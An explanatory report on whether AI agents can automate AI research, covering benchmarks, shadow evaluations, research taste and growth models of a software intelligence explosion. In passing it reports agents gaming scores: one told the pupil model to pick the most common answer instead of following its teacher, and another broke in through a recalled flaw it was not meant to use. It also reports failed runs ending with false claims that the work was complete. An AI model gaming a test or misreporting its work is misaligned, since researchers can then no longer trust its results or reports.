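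PostTrainBench tests agents on work closer to building a chatbot. An agent gets a pre-trained language model and must improve the model's score on a chosen benchmark. In OpenAI's Lite version, the agent has one AI chip, internet access and five hours, half the usual time. It must find or create training data, choose a method, and decide what to try after each result. Each of the 12 tasks pairs one of three small models with a test of mathematics, coding or the use of software tools.

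The score compares the agent's work with the version of the same model that its developer refined for general use:

Score = (agent's model − original model) / (developer's refined model − original model)

If the original model gets 20% on a mathematics test, the developer's version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the agent scores 0.75. OpenAI caps the score at 1, and an AI judge gives zero to agents that cheat. The professionals who made the developer's version needed one model that could handle many kinds of request, whereas the agent only has to raise a single score. Reaching 1 would therefore be impressive for five hours' work, but it would not make the agent as good as a professional post-training team.

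OpenAI's debugging test is closer to its researchers' ordinary work. It uses 41 real problems from the company's own experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve. In six of them, the model being tested must find misbehaviour in another model, or a flaw in a training environment, without being told what to look for. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of the problems, which was below OpenAI's indicative threshold for High. Failed experiments waste computing and time, so an agent that finds most such bugs could be valuable even if it had no research ideas.

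These tests belong to a set that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6 because models were nearing the maximum score on some of its older ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the company's new internal measure of self-improvement. Sol also did some of this work on a real product, Luna, a smaller model in the same family. From a short prompt, it found the training settings, selected the chips and ran the post-training script. That is a substantial job for an agent, though it is different from inventing a new way to train.

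Agents have made similar progress at reproducing published research. CORE-Bench tests whether they can reproduce a paper's results using its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and Anthropic reports that 15 months later they scored close to the maximum.

### Tuning a system or changing how it learns

Faster code, better data and better settings can improve a model without changing its learning rule. But a better learning rule may be worth more, because every later training run can use it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find one.

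Chi and colleagues took ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training or model-editing method. An agent had four hours on one advanced chip to change the code, and could check its ideas with a quick approximate test. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a test that the agent could not access. They ran and scored the original code in the same way, so only the agent's changes could explain a difference beyond ordinary variation between runs.

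The scale runs from 0, for a model that has learned nothing useful, to 1, for a perfect result. The original method scores 0.1. Six AI systems, at various levels of reasoning effort, made 290 attempts and averaged 0.166. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the agent made the code worse or produced no working model.

Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 kept the same learning procedure and adjusted things like training length, model size or numerical settings. The other 122 changed what the model learned from or how it learned, and averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. More reasoning effort raised the share of submissions making this second kind of change from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196.

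The stronger systems and those using more effort may have been more likely both to try changing the learning procedure and to make the changes work. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether pushing weaker agents to make such changes more often would help.

The low scores also don't show that the agents were worse than professionals. A score of 1 can require a model that answers every question correctly or predicts text perfectly, which no researcher could achieve in four hours. Chi and colleagues chose to compare agents with the original code rather than human experts, so nobody knows whether a good researcher would have scored 0.15 or 0.5.

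### Clear goals, quick scores and leaked answers

In all these tests, someone has chosen a problem worth solving and decided what counts as success. Lee notes that tasks at work are often less tidy, because they depend on other people's work, the goal may change, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Anthropic considers Claude at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still sees a large gap in choosing goals. In its November update, METR also found models weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

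Quick scoring lets agents try an idea during a test, see the result and correct course. It also lets companies train agents on similar tasks beforehand, using reinforcement learning. Agents may therefore be best at the kind of work that is easiest to test, but feedback in real model development is much slower.

Contamination, meaning that a model has seen the answers or something close to them during training, is harder to detect. OpenAI found an example in a cybersecurity test. GPT-6 Astra failed to attack a program through the one known flaw it was supposed to use, then broke in through a different flaw it recalled from training. Machine-learning benchmarks built from public competitions and code could reward memory in the same way. Remembering a published method is useful for an engineer, but it's poor evidence that an agent could solve a problem nobody has solved before.

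Tests can also underestimate agents. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because better instructions, more time or a better harness might reveal more ability. *Frontis-MA1* shows how much a harness can affect results. Few benchmarks give agents the budgets that a company would spend on an important problem.

Data from inside the companies suggest that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities overall. Naam estimates that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. For OpenAI, he estimates about 16 minutes after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests. He compares these task lengths, or horizons, with benchmark horizons that are 41 and 33 times as long. Those benchmark horizons are extrapolated from a general capability score, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But even the four-hour horizon he gives for Mythos Preview,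 an older model, is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Agents at OpenAI also complete much longer tasks, but less often. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* puts their success rate without human help at 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

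## Competence at open-ended research and at choosing what to study

High success rates on specified tasks are weak evidence that an AI system can do the work that comes before a task can be specified. In the example of the near-copies, a researcher had to suspect that the copies were doing harm and decide that this suspicion was more worth testing than any other. After the experiment, the researcher had to judge whether a small gain was real, and whether a failed run meant a bad idea or just a bad experiment. Researchers call this skill "research taste", and it includes choosing problems and experiments, judging results and dropping dead ends. An AI system without it could be an excellent research engineer but not a professional researcher.

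### Why taste is hard to test

Checking whether a research question was worth asking is harder than timing a piece of code, which a program can do in seconds. No program can check the choice of question, so someone has to do the research, and ideally also the research that the choice ruled out. That can take months, and even then a good idea may fail because of a bug.

Most tests therefore rely on expert opinion, and experts disagree a great deal. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

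Another problem is that an agent that proposes a promising follow-up to an old paper may be remembering what people did next. *rTaste* (2026) reduces this risk by using seven papers from August and September 2026, which had little follow-up work when the agents saw them in early October. The agents receive the paper and its code but no hint about what to study next. *Into the Unknown* (2026) uses 15 open problems, each with a direction for further work from an author of the original paper, and grades agents on how well they pursue it. Providing the direction makes grading easier but removes much of the need for taste in choosing what to study.

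Part of choosing a question is judging whether someone has already studied it, and that judgment can be checked. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests whether 22 models wrongly tell people that their new question is an old one, a failing that could be harmful in a research assistant.

### The AI Scientist and peer review

In 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese company, submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. The system had run the experiments and written the text. One paper scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The same year, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi into its main proceedings, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

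These were milestones, but an accepted paper is weaker evidence of research competence than it seems. Kirgis and colleagues point out that papers are inexpensive to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. The AI Scientist's success rate, at least, is known to be one in three. A reviewer with only a few hours may also be unable to tell whether a finding is correct or new.

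AI reviewers don't solve this. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes one that is 69% accurate, compared with 66% for human reviewers, though the two were measured on different sets of papers. This suggests that it is roughly as unreliable as human reviewers.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis, Kapoor and their team, mostly at Princeton and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted better judges, so they used what they call a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the problem and know it better than almost anyone.

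In the summer of 2026 they did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. The first was about whether a language model's persona, meaning its stable habits of behaviour, can be treated as a position in a space of traits and moved by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data have made TabPFN's predictions much less accurate, and that works without access to the correct answers.

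Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credits, separate computing for experiments and full access to the web. People stepped in three times, to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and to ask for a more readable draft. The authors then gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

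The agents handled the engineering well, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first ideas were also good, and both reviewers noticed that these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

The agents stopped exploring too early when those ideas didn't work immediately. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly because of small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. Instead, it concluded that no signal from inside the model could work and wrote a paper about that.

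Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called the agent's reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy. His own experience in the field confirmed its finding that the particular signals it had tried don't work, but its broader conclusion did not follow from that finding. This was an error of judgement, which a bug report would not have caught.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and the reviewer built into their setup never recommended acceptance. These reviews found many of the flaws that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked traits and weak tests, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but dull. Both agents also relied too heavily on the most lenient outside reviewer, and both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

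Models often stop before the work is done. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study of ten models in which three quarters of the failed runs in one harness ended with a message that the work was complete.

However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. If anything, the agents gave up their more exciting claims too readily.

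Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. The harness bug forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, losing some context each time. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. Still, the reviews are detailed enough for outsiders to judge, and the objections are hard to attribute to bias. More time probably wouldn't have helped, because the agents didn't use all the time they had.

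The team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent had the opposite problem with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It found and used a real dataset in which the data had changed over time or between settings, which the first agent had mostly failed to do. But like the first agent, it made no new contribution.

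The team planned further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5, but noted that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. No repeat with Fable or a GPT-6 model seems to have been published since. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* warns that an older model's score on a test may reveal little about a newer model. The rejections are therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about those of December.

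In shadow evaluations, people still choose the research question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) left that choice to the agent, giving it only one or two sentences about the research area. AI reviewers rated the agent's five papers as favourable or borderline for a workshop but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. In development runs, changing those sentences changed the kind of research the agent produced, so the person who wrote them still made part of the choice.

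### When a score does the work of taste

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, described earlier, seems to show the opposite. Its agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that automating this kind of research is already practical.

The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the human supervisors. A larger model is trained on answers the small model judges to be good, and the researcher must find a training method that lets the larger model outperform the smaller one. The agents, copies of Claude Opus 4.6, came up with their own hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings on a forum.

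The comparison was uneven, because the two people were improving four methods from earlier research, while the agents worked for a total of 800 hours and could try anything. But each agent-hour cost only about $22, so a company could easily afford to repeat the exercise.

The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method, which they developed on chat tasks, recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method, so the result may have been bad luck. But Anthropic observes that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities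 of the models and data they are given, which would produce this pattern.

Besides choosing the problem and writing the scoring, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents all settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. That is still a good result, but the vague suggestions raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 30 percentage points. The agents did much worse when Anthropic gave them more detailed guidance by prescribing a fixed sequence of planning and coding.

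Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. An agent that can't tell which of 100 ideas is best can try them all, if each trial takes few resources and the score is trustworthy. Neither condition is guaranteed. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the pupil to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries, but only because people could recognise them as cheating.

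*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses some of the worries about transfer. In this later study, agents worked on reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and had to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much harm to the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several tests probably helped, because a method that exploits a flaw in one test is less likely to raise scores on all of them.

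The agents' best methods also beat ideas from experienced researchers. More surprisingly, agents that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than agents that started from their own. Starting points did matter a lot in the weak-to-strong experiment, but the benefit there came from making the agents different from one another, which didn't require good suggestions.

So when a problem comes with good measurements, AI agents can now choose their own methods and may not need an expert's advice about them. The study covers only the "well-characterized" failures named in its title, which somebody has already noticed, defined and learned to measure. Anthropic adds that the automated audits are only a stand-in for real-world misbehaviour, and that nobody has tested whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

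### Choosing the next step

Other tests measure judgement directly. Anthropic reviewed records of its researchers working with Claude between January and March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, for instance while trying to explain why a training run kept crashing. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

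These moments were unusually easy to win because the person was about to go wrong. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a model generally won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second, it would beat the researcher overall only when the researcher was going wrong more than two thirds of the time. This comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because a strong move is hard to improve on and an equally good suggestion doesn't count as a win. But the 64% still doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

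The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. It could also be useful in practice, since a researcher who asks the model for a second opinion will avoid some detours, as long as they can tell when that opinion is better than their own.

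### Judging research proposals

These decisions come in the middle of a project, with a lot of context available. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose between whole projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores were at least two points apart and the researchers felt strongly about them.

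The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference between two proposals 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the best models at long practical tasks, did about as well as chance. Fable 5 agreed 69% of the time on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal followed that question.

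TASTE can't reliably rank the models because it has so few pairs that a single model's score can easily be ten points too high or too low. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Everyday judgement can also lag behind raw ability. Mowshowitz finds in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra is brilliant at very hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

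TASTE measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have succeeded. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. The 77% figure comes from pairs selected because the difference seemed clear. This is probably partly a reason to doubt the answer key and partly a reason to worry that models can't detect even the clearest differences.

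Hiding a proposal's source doesn't guarantee an impartial comparison with human work either. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), reviewers weren't told whether a proposal came from an AI agent or a published paper, but in about 86% of the reviews of agents' proposals, the reviewer correctly identified the proposal as AI-generated.

### Whether training can teach taste

On one view, taste is just another skill that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire. Anthropic calls this the less conservative reading of its evidence and compares taste to explaining jokes, solving riddles and understanding what other people believe, all of which language models used to be bad at. Researchers have often been too quick to declare a weakness permanent, though the more careful ones allow that it may be temporary. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a well-known 2024 paper, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct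 Reasoning Yet", whose title rightly left room for later improvement.

The other view is that research taste lacks the feedback that made those improvements possible. The internet is full of jokes and explanations of jokes, and almost anyone can tell whether an explanation is right. Reinforcement learning has improved agents fastest on tasks where a program can check the result. But researchers learn whether a project was a good choice months later, if ever, and until then experts' opinions of it agree only slightly more often than they would by chance. Anthropic accepts that good judgement may not come from more computing and data and might require a new idea, although it considers this unlikely.

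This second view explains the results better. Agents excel when a problem comes with a score, even if they have to invent the method, but struggle when they must judge their own work. However, this view may underestimate how much feedback companies can create.

AI reviewers are one possible source. They rejected the agents' drafts in the shadow evaluations, and Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable reviewer could drive rapid progress through reinforcement learning. But both drafts were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable. Training against an AI judge is also risky. In the self-play experiment described earlier, the judge's approval rose but the answers got no better.

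Records of past research are a more promising source of training data. Anthropic's next-step comparison already uses the end of a session to grade a decision made midway through, and a company with many thousands of such sessions could in principle train a model on similar grades. This would teach the model to avoid detours that waste an afternoon, but it is much less clear whether it would also help the model choose a year-long project.

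An experiment could test whether research taste transfers between areas. Developers would train a model on hindsight grades from one area of research, such as preparing training data, then have it choose from a list of new proposals in another, such as reinforcement learning. Experienced researchers would choose from the same list. Agents would then carry out all the proposals, including the ones nobody chose, so that the results would determine which choices were good. If the trained model chose much better than an untrained copy, and about as well as the researchers, taste would look like an ordinary skill that transfers. If it improved only in the area it had been graded on, each new field would need its own slow and expensive feedback. The test would have to be large, because reducing the error margin from ten percentage points to three takes about 1,000 comparisons instead of 92.

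Repeating the shadow evaluations with each new generation of models would be cheaper but less precise. If the original authors started accepting the agents' papers on fresh questions, it would be hard to argue that the agents lacked taste. If they kept rejecting the papers while the same models completed months of engineering on their own, the most likely explanation would be the missing feedback.

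## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

Even AI systems with good research taste might not set off an intelligence explosion. If they did all the research on their own software, each improvement would let a company run more of them on the same chips. But each improvement would also use up an idea, and the next one would probably be harder to find. The argument's third premise is that the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

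Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first researcher works alone and takes two months to write the two papers needed to double the efficiency of its software. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third 4.5, they take 1.5 months and then about 1.1. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and slows down if it takes more.

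### The growth model

Economists describe the same race with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work the same chips can do compared with the start, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

Growth rate of A = θ × L^λ / A^β

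where ^ marks a power and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the yearly percentage gain that the same group of researchers can achieve.

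Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

Growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, and if it is smaller, growth slows. This is usually expressed as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research, with a threshold of 1. The model in effect replaces the recalcitrance in Bostrom's formula with a quantity that researchers can try to estimate.

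Researchers can estimate r, the ratio λ/β, from periods when people did all the work. For software efficiency (A) to improve at a steady rate, A^β must grow as fast as L^λ, where L is research labour. This means A grows r times as fast as L. If software efficiency doubled three times while research labour doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

### Doubling times on either side of 1

The table takes β = 1 and assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

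| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain | Formal limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | 47 months | 15 years | None |
| 1 | The same | 30 months | 5 years | None |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 23 months | 35 months | 46 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 11.6 months | Just under 12 months | 12 months |

The formal limit is the moment when the equation gives infinite efficiency. At r = 2, the doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into a year.

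That infinity is an artifact of the model, because there is a limit to what a chip can do. As software approaches the physical limits, r has to fall, and it reaches zero when nothing is left to improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after full automation, efficiency can still rise by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion. At r = 1.2, a million-fold gain would take about 43 months.

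Practical limits could take effect sooner. At r = 2, the tenth doubling takes less than nine hours, whereas training a leading model takes weeks or months. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of the gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a run could take a third of the time and still use the equivalent of ten times as much computing. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

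The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how sharply it does so also depends on β. With β held at 1 and r at 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Eth and Davidson hold λ at 1 instead, which raises this to 35%. Even when progress is slowing like this, the first year can be very fast. In their example, the first doubling after full automation takes one month, and software becomes about 32 times as efficient in ten months. They compare this, very roughly, to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from hardware, spending and software combined.

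As in the example with Bostrom's formula, none of these curves contains a jump. At r = 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.2 months instead of 6, which would be hard to notice.

The pace could change more abruptly for a reason unrelated to r. Eth and Davidson expect a company that has fully automated its research to be able to run far more AI researchers than it ever had human ones. As a rough guess, this might cut the doubling time from six months to one or two. But they point out that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. If so, ten million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people, and the pace would change more gradually.

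### Research productivity in the wider economy

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared research effort with its results in several industries and across the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, US research inputs grew by 5.15% a year, to nearly 30 times their starting level, while productivity grew by 1.41% a year, to about 2.5 times its starting level. Dividing productivity growth by research growth gives an r of 0.27, and the paper's own method gives about 0.32.

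If AI research were like this, a self-improvement loop would die out almost at once. Bloom assumes that λ is 1 and estimates β at about 3.1. With those values, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before.

Computer chips are very different. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that between 2006 and 2022, the cost of computing on AI chips halved about five times for every doubling of cumulative research spending. They suspect that this is somewhat too high, but even half of it would be far above 1. So the loop can accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as they don't get harder to find too quickly.

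Erdil and colleagues reanalysed Bloom's data on the US economy and got an even lower r, about 0.25. They also found only weak evidence in the data that research drives productivity. Research and productivity both rise so steadily that their correlation is 0.974, so 67 annual figures can separate λ from β only about as well as three independent ones could. They could not statistically rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that more research makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, but the result shows how little can be learned from two series that rise together, even over 66 years, and the records for AI are much shorter.

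### Estimates for software

For software, Erdil and colleagues had good data on only one program, the chess engine Stockfish. Its developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the engine. The researchers used the number of tests to measure research effort. To measure progress, they converted the gains in playing strength into the extra computing that would have had the same effect. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is just over one standard error below the threshold of 1.

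The other estimates in the table use much less information. Forethought lists the central values.

| Type of software | Central estimate of r | Data on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0.8 | Detailed record, 2013 to 2024 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | One average growth rate |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | One average growth rate |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | One average growth rate |
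| Solvers for logical puzzles | 3.5 | One average growth rate |

Research effort is measured as the number of people who published on the subject, except for chess. None of the four higher values is significantly above 1. The 5th to 95th percentile range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4.

Some of the estimates also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one in the model. The threshold of 1 applies to the computing needed to run an AI researcher. The image-recognition figure concerns the computing needed to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure concerns how much experience a model needs to learn from. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary by the same researchers, gives most weight to the chess result because it has the best data. It describes an r above 1 as very plausible for software but doesn't present the evidence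 as strong.

Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a neural network. The growth model describes the average trend, but a good idea can still suddenly lift a program well above it, whatever the value of r.

### Forethought's case for a software-only explosion

Eth and Davidson start from these estimates and adjust them twice. They first raise r, because measures of training efficiency leave out much of what makes AI more productive. Better prompts, harnesses and post-training methods add to the gains from better training algorithms, and might as much as double r. New abilities might double it again. This gives a range of about 1 to 4, which would make software comparable to chips.

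They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing fast, and it would not be growing in a software-only explosion. They conclude that an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and nobody intervenes. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop alone sustains acceleration at about 50%.

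That seems a fair summary of how little anyone knows, because the measurements supply only the starting values. The adjustments are judgements, and any one of them is large enough to change the forecast from slowing progress to an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

A strength of the argument is that it needs no breakthrough or new factories. The kind of improvements researchers already make would be enough, provided that r is above 1 when full automation arrives. Eth and Davidson also argue that the physical limits are probably far away. They reason that humans were merely the first animals on Earth able to do science, so there is no reason to expect software that makes the best possible use of a chip to be only slightly better than a human-level researcher.

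### Whether researchers or chips deserve the credit

The most serious problem with the estimates is that AI companies acquired more researchers and more computing power at the same time. If researchers found better algorithms mainly because they could run more and bigger experiments, the estimates overstate how much progress came from adding researchers. A commenter on a forum version of *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Tamay Besiroglu, who worked on the Stockfish estimate, as noting that software and hardware have improved at strikingly similar rates. This holds before and after the rise of deep learning, and in other kinds of software.

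Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. About two thirds of research spending went on computing, so they give its growth twice the weight of staff growth. These figures give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

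But that is the return when researchers and computing both increase. If computing stays fixed and the two inputs combine in the simplest standard way (a Cobb–Douglas function), doubling the number of researchers produces only about 26% more research. This cuts r to a third of its value, or about 0.32, which happens to match Bloom's figure for the US economy. Ho and Whitfill find that the same cut brings all their estimates for AI software below 1, including those based on counts of published papers.

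Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments every year. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing. A huge workforce of AI researchers could design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before they waste a run, and stop a run once its result is clear. They could also concentrate on prompts and harnesses, which need little computing to test.

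Cheaper experiments matter most, because they could undo the cut entirely. If every doubling of software efficiency let the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, research labour and effective computing would grow together, and r would return to 0.96. If instead the useful experiments are always the largest ones, better algorithms would help much less. We can't tell from the historical figures which case is right. Researchers also disagree about how far extra labour can replace computing, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) discuss in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

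*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that training algorithms improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues take two possible explanations seriously. Many discoveries may help only on bigger computers, in which case progress would slow down once computing power stopped growing. Or researchers may have looked for methods that suit big computers because they kept getting bigger ones, and would find other methods if their supply of computing power were fixed.

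### Other problems with the data and the model

Some errors may make r look too low. Counts of papers on language omit ideas from other fields, such as the type of connection between layers that researchers developed for image recognition and that the transformer relies on. Figures from a single company also omit academic research. Staff and computing have probably grown more slowly in universities than in companies, so including universities would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

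The data on progress are no better. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate and had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it.

The equation may also fail under the conditions of an intelligence explosion. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not for a workforce that grows by several orders of magnitude. It sets no limit on parallel work, which implies that an infinite number of researchers would finish everything instantly, but Ho and Whitfill point out that some discoveries have to come before others.

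The simple model also assumes that AI researchers become more numerous but not more capable. Yet even unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would contribute very little to AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two effects. Better software increases effective computing power, and more capable AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. In the long run, the weaker effect determines how much research capacity grows, and an explosion happens only if the resulting returns exceed 1. A company that could run a billion AI researchers might therefore still not set off an explosion if those researchers learned the remaining human tasks too slowly.

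Ho and Whitfill think that analysing the same data further will add little, and that experiments would help more. A company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how many useful algorithms they find. It could also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. But the most informative experiments would have to be as large as the training runs of leading models, which few organisations can afford.

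### How strong the loop is now

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether today's loop, with people still in it, could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. Their paper, which first appeared in July 2026, multiplies three quantities:

Returns to research × research gained from more capable AI × capability gained from better software

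If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research, the same r as before, at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and doubling a model's effective compute has raised its score by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate by itself, each extra ECI point would therefore have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

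One estimate of how close AI companies are comes from comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The earlier model had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, while Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

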